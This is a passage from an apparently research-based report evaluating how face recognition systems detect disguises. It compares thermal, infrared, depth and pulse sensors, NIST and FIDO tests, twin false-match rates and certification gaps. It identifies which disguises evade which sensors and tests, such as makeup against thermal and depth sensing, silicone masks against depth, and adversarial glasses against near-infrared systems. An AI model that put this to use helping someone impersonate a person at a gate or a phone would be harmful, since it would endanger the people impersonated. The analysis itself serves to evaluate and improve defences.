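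It ranked third of the five on nylon masks worn over the face. On mannequins' faces, its equal error rate was 15.7%, and it raised false alarms on 42% of genuine faces when it missed 5% of the masks. Manasa and colleagues suspect that models of this type are more sensitive to the masks' surface texture and lighting, but they still consider them promising and plan to explore them further.

Taraghi and colleagues tried a pretrained transformer in place of the heat map that weights their seven patches. The transformer lowered the average error from 10.0% to 9.4%, while the heat map lowered it to 7.8%. Neither experiment supports the idea that a large pretrained model solves the problem of unfamiliar disguises. But FLIP dates from 2023 and newer models have appeared since, and testing one model on one kind of mask is too little evidence to judge the whole approach.

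### NIST's test of 82 detectors

Developers usually test their detectors on data they chose themselves. In its September 2023 evaluation, NIST gave 82 algorithms from 45 developers the same test, using photographs and videos it kept private. The evaluation, by Ngan and colleagues, covered only software that works on ordinary two-dimensional images. NIST does not appear to have published a later edition.

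The evaluation covered nine types of attack. Ngan and colleagues report that several developers' algorithms were good at detecting flexible silicone masks, printed photographs, replays, and the protective masks people wear against infection. Other types produced high error rates with every algorithm. According to ID Tech Wire's *Aware Outperforms in NIST's FATE Presentation Attack Program*, NIST apparently did not disclose the details of all nine, so it is unclear whether makeup was one of them.

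Companies have published some of their own results. Biometric Update's *ID R&D claims leadership among ‘extremely accurate’ leaders in NIST PAD test* reports that ID R&D's algorithm missed almost no print or replay attacks. Silicone masks seem to have been harder to detect. Biometric Update's *Alice gets high scores for PAD face biometric ID verification* relays a developer's announcement that its algorithm was one of only three to keep false alarms below 5% in the silicone-mask test.

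For its "convenience" ranking, NIST fixed the false-alarm rate at 1% and compared the share of attacks that each program caught. CyberLink's software caught every attack in three video tests at this setting, according to ID Tech Wire's *CyberLink Nabs Top Spot in FATE's Video Convenience Category*. Taraghi and colleagues' detector caught 25% of silicone masks at the same false-alarm rate, but the images and masks were different, so the gap doesn't measure how much better the commercial software is.

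All of the attacks in NIST's test had already appeared in public sources, and Ngan and colleagues note that developers could have prepared for them. In Goodfellow's terms, the attackers had moved first, so a silicone mask designed to defeat the same software might succeed more often than the attacks tested.

Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* reports that combining several detectors improved performance in the evaluation. This works best when the detectors have different weaknesses. On SiW-Mv2, for example, SRENet caught every transparent mask but missed a fifth of the imitation makeup, while the newer detector caught all of the makeup but missed more than half of the transparent masks. Running both would cover those two gaps, although their false alarms could add up. It might help much less with silicone masks, since each detector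 missed at least 66% of them.

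## Detecting a disguise with heat, infrared, depth and pulse

An ordinary camera records roughly the light that people see, so a disguise that looks natural to a guard may leave few traces in a colour image. Other sensors record light outside the visible range or measure distance, and software can search ordinary video for the slight colour change that each heartbeat causes in skin. A mask hides the skin from all of these methods, but makeup lies on warm, living skin and does not change the shape of the face, so they may detect nothing unusual.

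### Heat

Warm objects give off long-wave infrared radiation, and warmer ones give off more. A thermal camera turns this radiation into an image without a lamp. A bare face appears bright in the image, while a silicone mask appears darker because it starts near room temperature and covers the warm skin.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a simple detector based on this difference in 2018, using their six custom silicone masks. Their software found the face in a colour image, then averaged the brightness of the same area in the thermal image. A low average indicated a mask. With a thermal camera that cost about $500, the equal error rate was 7.5%. At a setting where the detector missed 5% of the masks, it raised false alarms on about 10% of genuine faces.

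Glasses caused some of the errors because they make a genuine face look cooler. Others occurred when the software misplaced the face and included cool background in the average. A mask also warms up as it is worn, which could help an attacker who has spent half an hour in a queue wearing one.

The same institute, Idiap, tested more masks in 2019. Its *XCSMAD (eXtended Custom Silicone Mask Attack Dataset)* contains 295 attack videos made with 21 masks of 17 people, and 240 videos of genuine faces. The team used two thermal cameras, the cheap one from 2018 and a research model with four times as many pixels. The cheap camera detected masks as well as the expensive one, which would make sense if overall warmth matters more than fine detail. Combining thermal, colour and near-infrared images improved detection further.

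Makeup is too thin to stay much cooler than the face beneath it. A detector that averages brightness therefore has almost nothing to measure.

### Near and short-wave infrared

Visible light ends at a wavelength of about 700 nanometres (nm). Near-infrared light has slightly longer wavelengths, and short-wave infrared has longer ones still. A face gives off hardly any light at these infrared wavelengths, so the device shines its own lamps on the face and records the reflection.

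Short-wave infrared can distinguish skin from many other materials because water absorbs it strongly near 1,430 nm. Skin contains a lot of water and looks very dark at 1,450 nm, while a paper mask stays light. Heusch, George and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Models and Shortwave Infrared Information to Detect Face Presentation Attacks*, compared images at two wavelengths, pixel by pixel:

d = (I₁ − I₂) / (I₁ + I₂)

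I₁ and I₂ are the brightnesses of the same spot at the two wavelengths. The team added a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. In a made-up example, skin reflects 50% of the light at 1,200 nm and 10% at 1,450 nm, while a mask reflects 50% and 40%. Then d is 0.67 for the skin but only 0.11 for the mask. If the lamps are half as bright, all the readings halve and d stays the same.

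Two networks that used such differences caught every mask, mannequin head and replay in the test and raised false alarms on 0.9% to 2.2% of genuine presentations. An older method did much worse on partial disguises. It classified each pixel as skin or not skin and averaged the results. Because most of each face was still skin, it missed 99.8% of the makeup, tattoos, glasses and wigs.

These detectors can become less accurate when the equipment changes. When Heusch and colleagues tested their networks on another laboratory's images, the better one had an equal error rate of 22.8%, mainly because genuine faces received widely scattered scores. The other laboratory had used fewer wavelengths, and its images also differed in other ways.

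### Depth

A depth sensor can use two cameras side by side. A nearby point shifts more between the two images than a distant one:

distance = f · b / shift

Here f is the focal length in pixels and b is the gap between the cameras. If f is 1,000 and b is 5 cm, a cheek 50 cm away shifts by 100 pixels, and the tip of the nose, 2 cm closer, shifts by about 104. On a flat photograph facing the cameras, the cheek and the nose shift equally. Some sensors replace one of the cameras with a projector that casts a pattern of dots, but the geometry is the same.

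Depth therefore works well for detecting photographs but much less well for detecting masks, which have their own nose and cheeks. Face paint doesn't change the depth of the face at all. Hair, reflective spectacles and strong sunlight can also cause gaps or errors in the measurement.

### Pulse

Some of the light that falls on a face enters the skin and scatters back out. *Multispectral, Fluorescent and Photoplethysmographic Imaging for Remote Skin Assessment* explains that the volume of blood in the skin changes with each heartbeat, and so does the amount of light the blood absorbs. A video at 20 frames per second captures about 20 stages of each beat. Software averages the colour over an area of skin and checks for a regular rise and fall.

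A mask covers the skin that would produce the pulse signal. Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention an earlier team that detected rigid masks this way. But the signal is faint. Kiddle, Barham and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Region of Interest Selection in Remote Photoplethysmography*, list ambient light, skin thickness, facial movement and skin tone among the things that affect it. They recorded each person for 60 seconds, which is much longer than people want to wait at a gate.

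There is little evidence on makeup. *Automated Remote Pulse Oximetry System (ARPOS)* reported in 2022 finding no research on the subject. Its own evidence came from one participant, whose lip readings became more accurate when she repeated the test without lipstick.

Other experiments included a few people in makeup. *Non-contact imaging of peripheral hemodynamics during cognitive and psychological stressors* reports a mean heart-rate error of 0.30 beats per minute for 25 people, four of whom wore makeup. Even if those four had caused all of the error, their average would be under 2 beats per minute (0.30 × 25 / 4 ≈ 1.9), so a pulse was clearly detectable. In *Measurement of heart rate variability using off-the-shelf smart phones*, two older methods overestimated one measure of the variation between beats by 50 to 121 milliseconds on three videos with makeup, where the true values were between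 19 and 30 milliseconds. A newer method stayed within 7 milliseconds of the true values. These errors matter less for detecting a disguise, because detecting a pulse is easier than timing individual beats.

A pulse detector is a poor defence against makeup. An imitator wearing makeup has a real pulse, so she passes as a living person if the detector can read it. If heavy makeup blocks the signal, the detector will also reject people who wear heavy makeup for innocent reasons.

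### Error rates by sensor

How useful a sensor appears depends on which disguises are tested. *Biometric Face Presentation Attack Detection with Multi-Channel Convolutional Neural Network* (2019) introduced a dataset with 72 people and 1,332 attacks, recorded in colour, depth, near-infrared and thermal images. It includes masks and joke glasses but no makeup. In the first tests on it, thermal and near-infrared images were the most informative.

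Heusch and colleagues then recorded a wider range of disguises. Their collection has 2,349 attack videos and 555 genuine ones, each two seconds long, and adds short-wave infrared. The makeup styles were heavy contouring, painted patterns and imitation of another person, usually someone famous. The team warmed some of the masks and mannequin heads before filming to make them harder to detect with the thermal camera.

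In *A Comprehensive Evaluation on Multi-channel Biometric Face Presentation Attack Detection*, George, Geissbühler and Marcel (2022) trained the same type of network on each sensor's images from this collection. They removed wigs, ordinary-looking glasses and the lightest makeup, because these could pass for everyday appearance. The table gives the average of the missed-attack and false-alarm rates. For each of the last two columns, the team left that column's kind of disguise out of training.

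| Sensor | Masks, mannequin heads and replays | Makeup, tattoos and glasses | Makeup, not in training | Silicone masks, not in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.6% | 14.8% | 32.3% | 11.0% |
| Thermal | 0.9% | 50.0% | 49.9% | 47.3% |
| Depth | 3.8% | 48.7% | 50.1% | 41.6% |
| Near-infrared | 0.1% | 39.6% | 46.5% | 26.6% |
| Short-wave infrared | 1.8% | 9.2% | 38.6% | 0.0% |
| Colour and near-infrared | 0.0% | 7.4% | 46.2% | 13.5% |
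| Colour and short-wave infrared | 2.0% | 0.0% | 23.1% | 0.3% |

The team set each threshold to give 1% false alarms on separate data. If the false-alarm rate stayed near 1% in the test, a detector with an average of 50% missed almost every attack, and one with an average of 9.2% missed about 17%. Thermal and depth images thus revealed almost none of the makeup, tattoos and glasses. Near-infrared images alone did little better, but adding them to colour images halved the error from colour alone.

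Only short-wave infrared beat the colour camera on partial disguises, and that advantage may not be due to makeup. Heusch and colleagues report separate missed-attack rates for a colour detector and one that used short-wave infrared.

| Disguise | Colour | Short-wave infrared |
|---|---|---|
| Makeup | 7.7% | 13.8% |
| Tattoos | 0.0% | 95.7% |
| Glasses | 69.3% | 0.6% |
| Wigs | 95.2% | 94.7% |

The colour camera did better than short-wave infrared on makeup and far better on the removable tattoos, which do not show up in short-wave infrared. Short-wave infrared did better on glasses, whose material differs from skin. These different strengths help explain why the combination made no errors on partial disguises that it had trained on. Arab and colleagues' makeup detector also needed both kinds of image.

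The 0.0% is uncertain because the genuine faces in the test came from only 16 people. Even if 17% of all people set off false alarms, a group of 16 would include none of them about 5% of the time (0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05). When the network had not trained on makeup, the combination's average error was 23.1%, so it missed nearly half of the made-up faces if false alarms stayed near 1%. An extra sensor therefore helps detect familiar makeup, but a new style could still evade detection.

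Neither team reports separate results for imitation makeup. Both group it with contouring and painted patterns as concealment, although it is the type most relevant to impersonation. Painted patterns are probably easier to detect than a careful copy of another woman's complexion, so the averages may overstate how well imitation makeup is detected.

### Makeup in the training data

Training a thermal detector on makeup can make it worse at detecting masks. George and colleagues' thermal network had an average error of 0.9% when they trained and tested it only on masks, mannequin heads and replays. When they included all the disguises, the error rose to 44.9%. At a 1% false alarm rate, that means the network missed about 561 of 632 attacks. Makeup, tattoos and glasses made up 192 of these attacks, so the network must have missed at least 369 of the other 440, or 84%.

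A likely explanation is that the training examples conflicted. The network was trained to label a warm face in makeup as an attack and an equally warm bare face as genuine, so it could no longer rely on warmth. A threshold that accepted genuine faces then also accepted most of the masks. The same problem may explain the 47.3% for unfamiliar silicone masks, since that network had also trained on makeup.

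The result depends on the network, however. Another design had an error of 19.1% on the same thermal images. A detector that caught every mask but missed every partial disguise would have an error of about 16%, so the second design may have kept most of its ability to detect masks. An operator could avoid the problem by training the thermal detector only on masks and using another sensor to detect makeup.

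### Comparing faces in another kind of light

A sensor that doesn't register makeup could still help the face comparison. If a tattoo disappears in short-wave infrared, for example, a recognition system working at those wavelengths has a clear image of the face beneath. Makeup can also make a nose look narrower, but a system that compared depth measurements with the target's stored face shape could still find that the nose was too wide.

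The detectors in the table cannot do this, because they examine only the live face and have no stored shape to compare it with. Rathgeb and colleagues compared depth, but they estimated it from colour photographs, and pigment can distort those estimates. A depth sensor measures the real surface. The comparison would help less against a custom silicone mask, since the mask also copies the target's shape.

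Patterned glasses can fool near-infrared face recognition as well as colour systems. In *Accessorize in the Dark*, Cohen and Sharif adapted the glasses to near-infrared systems. On average, physical attempts at impersonation succeeded 77.77% of the time, and attempts at concealment 98.33% of the time. There was reason to expect more resistance than from colour systems, because near-infrared images vary less with the lighting and contain less information for an attacker to manipulate. Against a network trained to resist worn disguises, impersonation fell to 36.66%, but concealment still succeeded 96.66% of the time.

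The attackers in these tests had full access to the network. The software also returned the most similar person in its gallery without requiring a minimum score, which makes impersonation easier than at a gate that requires a high score. Cohen and Sharif found that glasses computed for one network often fooled another, so keeping the network secret gives only partial protection.

### What a phone measures

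According to Apple's security documentation, the iPhone X projects thousands of infrared dots onto the face and reads them back to form a depth map. It also takes a flat infrared image. Because the infrared light comes from the phone, the phone measures shape and reflection, not body heat. Gilmer and colleagues use the word "heatmap" in their example of the stolen iPhone X, which incorrectly suggests that the phone measures temperature. Apple puts the false match rate at less than one in a million.

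In November 2017, soon after the iPhone X went on sale, the Vietnamese security company Bkav published a video of one being unlocked by a mask, whose materials it said cost about $150. Bkav had first scanned the owner's face in detail, which a thief could hardly do unnoticed. A demonstration on one phone doesn't establish a success rate, and press reports at the time noted that no independent researchers had confirmed the result. The mask counts as an unconstrained input because it was a patchwork that a guard would not have mistaken for a real face.

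The 2026 phone tests by Chen, Lyu and colleagues are better evidence because their results include failures as well as successes. Custom masks often unlocked devices that rejected every flat image. This is consistent with depth sensing, which can detect that an image is flat but can miss a mask shaped like a face. However, the manufacturers are unnamed, and some may not have used depth sensing.

### Cost

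George and colleagues list approximate 2022 prices for their equipment: $150 for the depth camera, $1,250 for the near-infrared camera, $1,300 for the colour camera, $10,500 for the thermal camera and $31,500 for the short-wave infrared camera. These are laboratory models, and tasks that need little detail can use much cheaper ones, such as the $500 thermal camera. Pulse detection needs a longer video but no extra hardware.

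iPhones with Face ID have depth and near-infrared sensors, while many other phones rely on the ordinary front camera for face unlock. Laptops that use Microsoft's Windows Hello for face login have a near-infrared camera. Near-infrared recognition is also common in access control, according to Cohen and Sharif, but equipment at gates varies. Thermal and short-wave infrared cameras are not standard on phones or laptops. A typical device may therefore have the sensors that stop a photograph, but lack the one that added most to a colour camera's ability to detect makeup.

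Short-wave infrared may not have to stay so expensive. When George and colleagues reduced their images to the detail of a 64-by-64-pixel sensor, the combination with colour still made no errors on the makeup, tattoos and glasses it had trained on. On unfamiliar disguises, adding a single short-wave band at 1,450 nm to the colour image gave an average error of 6.8%, compared with 6.9% for all seven bands. Its error on unfamiliar makeup was still 25.2%.

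## Look-alikes, false alarms and untested disguises

More training examples and better sensors can make a detector more accurate, but even unlimited training would leave some errors, because a disguised face and a genuine one can produce the same recording. A twin or close look-alike can also pass as the target without a disguise.

### A limit on every detector

A detector receives a recording, such as a colour image or a thermal video, and either raises an alarm or stays silent. However complicated its calculations are, it divides all possible recordings into those that set off the alarm and those that don't. Call the first group A. If P(A) is the probability that a recording of a disguised face falls into A, and Q(A) is the same probability for a genuine face, then

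catch rate − false-alarm rate = P(A) − Q(A)

The catch rate is 1 minus the missed-attack rate. The total variation distance between disguised and genuine recordings is the largest difference in probability that any choice of A can produce. It is 0 if both kinds of face produce every recording equally often, and 1 if no recording could come from both. It follows that

catch rate ≤ false-alarm rate + total variation distance

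If the distance is 0.10 and the operator allows 1% false alarms, no detector can catch more than 11% of the disguises. A detector that decides partly at random can't do better, because its error rates are averages of the error rates of non-random detectors.

This is a standard result in hypothesis testing, the part of statistics for deciding which of two sources produced an observation. In 1933, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that, for a given false-alarm rate, the set A that catches the most disguised faces contains the recordings that are most probable for a disguised face relative to a genuine one.

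Even the best detector may fall well short of the limit. Suppose a sensor reports only whether a face is matt, normal or glossy. Genuine faces are split 50%, 40% and 10% among these categories, and disguised faces 45%, 35% and 20%, so the distance is 0.10. An alarm for every glossy face catches 20% of disguises but also stops 10% of genuine users. The operator could cut false alarms to 1% by raising the alarm for only one glossy face in ten, but that would catch just 2% of disguises. The distance is also 0.10 if one disguise in ten has a visible seam and the other nine look exactly like bare faces, but in that case an alarm for seams catches 10% of disguises with no false alarms.

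Fenaux and Kerschbaum's ζ is the size of the same difference for one particular judge, so the distance is the largest ζ any judge could achieve with the same data. A good test result therefore shows that the distance is large. For example, Idiap's cheap thermal camera missed 5% of silicone masks with about 10% false alarms, so the distance for those masks is at least about 0.85, apart from sampling error. A bad result is only weak evidence that the distance is small, because somebody may still find a better judge.

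The distance between recordings of disguises and recordings of real faces depends on the sensor. At 20 metres, passers-by could hardly tell silicone masks from faces, but the same masks may look very different from skin in a thermal image. Running the recording through a larger network cannot increase the distance, because the network adds no information. A second sensor, a longer video or the enrolled photograph can increase it.

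Nobody knows the distance for real disguises, and estimating it reliably for whole images would take far more examples than researchers have. The distance also changes when attackers adjust their masks to the detector because, as Gilmer and colleagues point out, such attacks have no fixed distribution.

### Twins

An identical twin who tries to unlock her sister's phone shows the camera a real, undisguised face. The detector is therefore no more likely to flag her than anyone else, and only the face comparison can reject her.

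Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, measured how often algorithms mistake one twin for the other. Their two collections, one from an annual twins festival and the other from US travel and immigration records, held 5,938 images of 698 pairs of twins. For each algorithm, they set the threshold to give a false match rate of 0.01% between unrelated people of the same sex. The table shows the false match rates for festival twins at that threshold, for five algorithms that were among the best on ordinary police photographs.

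| Algorithm | Identical twins | Fraternal twins, same sex | Fraternal twins, different sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| sensetime-006 | 99.6% | 81.2% | 2.9% |
| sensetime-005 | 99.6% | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| paravision-010 | 99.5% | 78.3% | 4.4% |
| psl-009 | 99.5% | 84.8% | 16.2% |
| idemia-008 | 99.6% | 78.3% | 5.9% |

The festival photographs of each pair were taken on the same day, which may have raised the scores a little. Older twins scored lower than younger ones, but usually still above the threshold. A handful of algorithms matched few identical twins to each other, but also failed to match two pictures of the same twin.

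Fraternal twins share about half their genes, as ordinary siblings do, so their results suggest that a woman who borrows her sister's passport may need little or no makeup. But the test doesn't show how often ordinary sisters would match, because they differ in age and the team excluded people labelled as siblings from the festival data.

A system can fail to tell almost any identical twins apart and still have a very low overall false match rate. Grother, of NIST, estimates that 0.7% of people in the United States have an identical twin. At that rate, a million people would include at most 3,500 pairs of identical twins, out of about 500 billion possible pairs. Even if the system matched every pair of twins, they would add only 0.000000007 to the overall false match rate.

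Hanaoka and colleagues found that algorithms had become better at recognising ordinary faces but not at telling same-sex twins apart. They consider a higher threshold impractical because it would reject too many genuine users.

Newer results support them. In *Revisiting Face Recognition for Monozygotic Twins*, Zang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested twelve versions of face recognition software on photographs of 80 pairs of celebrity twins. The versions came from four open networks, each trained separately on three datasets. They had to decide whether two photographs showed one person or both twins, and were right 73% to 77% of the time (guessing would give 50%). On five standard tests with ordinary faces, they averaged at least 97%.

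These accuracies can't be compared with NIST's false match rates, because Zang and colleagues chose their thresholds using other pairs of twins. They note that a network could be 75% accurate on their test and still accept 99% of twins at an ordinary threshold. Even with a threshold set for twins, the best network would accept nearly a quarter of the twins and reject nearly a quarter of genuine users if the two kinds of error were equally common.

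Accuracy was at least 90% for 17 of the 80 pairs and below 60% for seven. In the examples that the networks separated well, most faces looked straight at the camera, while the difficult examples included caps, turned heads and hair over the forehead. A passport gate that controls the pose might therefore do somewhat better than these web photographs suggest.

### Moles that the software ignores

More than half of the celebrity pairs have a mole or another skin mark that could distinguish them. To test whether one of the best-performing networks used such marks, Zang and colleagues took three of the pairs, erased the marks from one twin's photographs and compared the pictures again. The results hardly changed. The embeddings of each original and its edited copy were also almost identical, so the marks had practically no influence.

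They suggest several reasons. Twins are rare in the training data, so using moles would do little to improve the network's performance in training. Developers also mirror many training images, which puts the same mole on the left cheek in one picture and on the right in another. Retraining the network without mirrored images gave 78.6% accuracy, which was not significantly better than before.

Other software does use skin marks. Zang and colleagues describe a system by Brahmbhatt and co-workers that detects marks automatically. It reached 96% accuracy on 74 pairs of twins, but its developers had chosen the most suitable photographs. Hanaoka and colleagues mention a patented method from 2004 that compares skin texture and needs about 120 pixels between the eyes. Many recognition networks shrink the face well below that size, which removes the skin detail.

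If a system relied on skin marks to tell twins apart, a twin could use makeup to cover a mole or paint one on. The makeup would be hard to detect because it would span only a few millimetres. Skin texture over a larger area would be harder to copy, but also harder to record in poor light.

NIST has since added a twins demonstration to its evaluations, according to Biometric Update's *NIST splits FRVT into face biometrics and facial analysis evaluations*. *AHAN* (2026), which proposes a network for verifying identical twins, acknowledges that no method yet solves the problem in all conditions.

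### Unrelated look-alikes

Comparable false match rates for unrelated look-alikes on current systems are harder to find, partly because researchers must first decide who counts as a look-alike. According to Zang and colleagues' summary, Sami and co-workers trained a separate measure of facial similarity and used twins to set the standard for a look-alike. By that standard, look-alikes were rare in the collections they searched.

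A face with few or no matches in a collection of volunteers may have several in a whole country. At a false match rate of one in a million, a given target would match ten strangers on average in a population of ten million. An attacker who tried undisguised people at random would rarely find one of them, but an attacker who could search through photographs might. The ten would not necessarily look like the target to a guard, since software and people make different mistakes. The number of matches would also vary between targets, and somebody with an unusual face might have none.

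An attacker who already resembles the target also needs less makeup. The less he wears, the closer his recordings are to those of genuine users, and the fewer such attacks even the best possible detector could catch.

### A thousand false alarms for one disguise

Suppose that one in every 100,000 people who use a gate is wearing a disguise, and that the gate's detector has a missed-attack rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The share of disguises is invented, because nobody knows the real one. Among 100,000 people, the detector would on average produce

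true alarms: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

false alarms: 99,999 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

Only about one alarm in 1,050 would be true. A detector that caught every disguise would raise the number of true alarms from 0.95 to 1, but the thousand false alarms would remain. If disguises were a hundred times as common, about one alarm in 12 would be true.

In the original example, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 105,000 for half of the alarms to be real. To be reasonably sure of such a rate, a tester would need more than 300,000 independent genuine presentations with no false alarms. Heusch and colleagues' collection of infrared videos has only 555 genuine presentations.

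Whether a thousand false alarms are acceptable depends on how each one is handled. On a phone, the owner may spend a few seconds entering a PIN. At a border, an officer who spends two minutes on each alarm would take 33 hours to check a thousand. He would find about one disguise in that time, so he may come to expect every alarm to be false.

A second detector could help screen the alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, the false alarms would drop from 1,000 to 10, while the gate would still catch 0.90 disguises on average. But both detectors would examine the same face, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. A scar or heavy foundation that sets off one may also set off the other.

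### Who gets stopped

A false-alarm rate of 1% could mean that everyone is stopped about once in a hundred visits, or that a few people are stopped repeatedly. In an invented example, 2% of travellers have a false-alarm rate of 25.5% and everyone else has a rate of 0.5%. The overall rate is still 1%, but the small group receives 51% of the false alarms. Someone in that group who travels 20 times a year would be stopped about five times a year, while anyone else who travels as often would be stopped about once in ten years.

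People who wear heavy makeup are an obvious candidate for such a group, but there is little direct evidence. Arab and colleagues' test included people in cosmetic makeup, but it produced only three false alarms, too few to tell whether makeup wearers are more likely to trigger them.

Published detector tests don't seem to include separate error rates for people with burns, birthmarks, facial paralysis or a facial prosthesis. Scar tissue can lack the pores and fine lines that a texture detector uses to identify skin, so the detector may mistake it for a mask. A prosthetic nose may be made of silicone, and a detector that looks for silicone would then wrongly flag the wearer as disguised. More training examples would not fully solve this if the prosthesis and a partial mask produce the same data. Comparing the face with the enrolled photograph could help if the person looked much the same at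 enrolment.

The industry's main fairness test doesn't cover these groups. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body, certifies biometric components for login devices and face checks for remote identity verification. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) includes an optional test for differences by age, gender and skin tone, in which the system must reject fewer than 6% of genuine attempts in each group. The test counts rejections by the system as a whole, so it doesn't separate a detector's false alarms from failed comparisons.

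Testers would have to recruit people with facial differences deliberately, as well as add a category for them. The test requires only 245 people, so if one person in a hundred had a relevant condition, the sample would include two or three of them.

### What a certificate covers

Companies often advertise that their detector has passed a test under ISO/IEC 30107-3. That standard covers how to test and report, and it requires testers to report each kind of attack separately. Certifiers decide which attacks to use and how many may succeed. The 2017 edition also distinguishes tests of the detector alone, of the equipment that captures the image, and of the whole system. A buyer therefore needs to know which kinds of attack the laboratory tried and which parts of the system it tested.

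The FIDO Alliance groups attacks by the effort they require.

| Level | Effort | Face attacks | Number of kinds tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Up to a day, no expertise | Printed photographs, photographs on a screen, simple deepfakes made from one photograph | 6 |
| B | Up to a week, some skill | Paper masks, replayed videos, simple deepfakes made from several images | 8 |
| C | More than a week, expert skill | Silicone, ceramic and theatrical masks, 3D-printed faces, advanced deepfakes | None |

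The required tests thus leave out silicone masks. Makeup isn't listed as a face attack at any level, and the FIDO Alliance says it has not included twins. A guard would easily notice most of the tested attacks, such as a paper mask or a tablet held up to the lens. A product can therefore earn the certificate without being tested against any of the disguises most likely to count as non-suspicious inputs.

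The fourteen kinds may also be less varied than they seem, because photographs from two makes of printer count as two kinds, as do photographs shown on two models of phone. However, half of the Level B attacks have to be tailored to the product's technology, and laboratories must check that each artefact is good enough to be a fair test.

For each kind of attack, the laboratory makes one artefact for each of 15 enrolled people and presents it ten times, for 150 attempts in total. The limits apply to the standard's IAPAR, the share of attempts that get past the whole system. For login devices, the limit is 15% at the lower certification levels and 7% at the higher ones. For remote identity checks, it is 7% for each kind of attack and 4% for all attacks combined.

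A limit of 7% allows ten successes in 150 attempts, so a product could pass even if the attack worked every time against one of the 15 people and never against the others. Even a test with no successful attacks can miss vulnerable users. If an attack worked reliably against 18% of all users, a group of 15 would include none of them about 5% of the time (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05).

The laboratory also has to give the developer its recipes and materials well before the test. This makes the test easier to repeat and to dispute, but it also lets the developer prepare for the attacks. A detector that passes has coped with attacks its developer knew about in advance, but an intruder would give no warning.

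Some commercial laboratories go further. iBeta, which tests biometric products in the United States, introduced a third level of face testing in 2025. This level includes custom-made hyper-realistic masks, according to *iBeta’s biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*, a sponsored article in Biometric Update. The testers have more time and money than at the two lower levels, learn about the product in advance and adjust the lighting to favour the attack. This is much closer to what a well-funded impersonator would do. However, the article doesn't mention makeup. Companies may also try again after a failure, so a pass doesn't necessarily mean the first version resisted the masks.

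Different test schemes may also measure different things. FIDO certification tests the full system, including the comparison, according to iBeta's *ISO PAD and FIDO Comparison* (2022). A test of the detector alone gives a missed-attack rate. A silicone mask that resembles nobody could count as a successful attack in a detector test but would almost always fail in a full-system test, because it wouldn't match the enrolled person.

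The US government's main rules for online identity are NIST's Digital Identity Guidelines (SP 800-63). Revision 3 recommended that a system resist at least 90% of attempts at each relevant kind of attack, but didn't list the kinds. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that Revision 4 added requirements for detecting injection attacks, in which someone bypasses the camera and feeds a false image into the system. These checks don't detect a person in a mask or makeup, because that image comes from the real camera.

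Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues write that developers need new, specific countermeasures whenever a new attack appears. A certificate is therefore best read as a list of the attacks a product resisted on a certain date. The missed-attack rate for a disguise not on the list could be anything up to 100%.

### Attempt limits, PINs and guards

Operators can reduce the damage from missed disguises without improving the detector, for example by limiting the number of attempts. FIDO's rules for remote identity checks allow at most five transactions, each of which may include several captures. If an attacker had a 15% chance of success per transaction, the limit for login devices, five independent transactions would give him a 56% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.85⁵). Without a cap, he would almost certainly succeed eventually. The cap doesn't protect a user if the copy of their face works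 every time, because the attacker succeeds at the first attempt.

Limits on failed attempts are harder to enforce at a door where the system compares each face with a list of employees. An intruder doesn't claim to be a particular employee, so the system has no account to lock, and if he changes his disguise, it may not recognise him as the person who just failed. A limit that stopped the system from checking faces would help a person trying to avoid a watch list.

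A second factor, such as a PIN or a card, works even against an identical twin. Suppose a thief's disguise succeeds 7% of the time, and he has five guesses at a random four-digit PIN, which gives him a 0.05% chance of getting it right. If the system requires both and the two are independent, he succeeds 0.0035% of the time. But many phones accept the PIN as an alternative when face recognition fails, so that false alarms don't lock out genuine users. The thief then needs only one of the two, and his chance is slightly over 7%, a little higher than if the phone used face recognition alone.

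A guard who compares each person with the photograph the system returns can stop many wearers of patterned glasses but is much less useful against a good imitation. In Noyes and Jenkins's experiment, strangers accepted roughly 16% of amateur impersonations of a similar-looking colleague. A close resemblance can mislead both the guard and the software, so their errors overlap.

Unlike the network that ignored moles, people can use skin marks to tell identical twins apart. Zang and colleagues describe an experiment by Biswas and co-workers in which 25 people judged whether pairs of photographs showed one person or identical twins. With unlimited time, they averaged 93% correct, and the best got every pair right. They mentioned moles, scars or freckles for more than 40% of the pairs they judged correctly, but for only 15% of those they got wrong. People are not reliably better than networks,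 however. In another study, by Parde and co-workers, a recognition network did better than nearly all of the 87 students who took part.

The people in Biswas's experiment also knew that any pair might be twins. A guard at a gate has no reason to suspect it unless the system alerts him. An operator could record at enrolment that an employee has a twin and ask the guard to check for a particular mole, or require a card from that employee every time. This would be practical for an office with a few hundred staff, where two or three might have an identical twin, but not for a border crossing, where most travellers are strangers.
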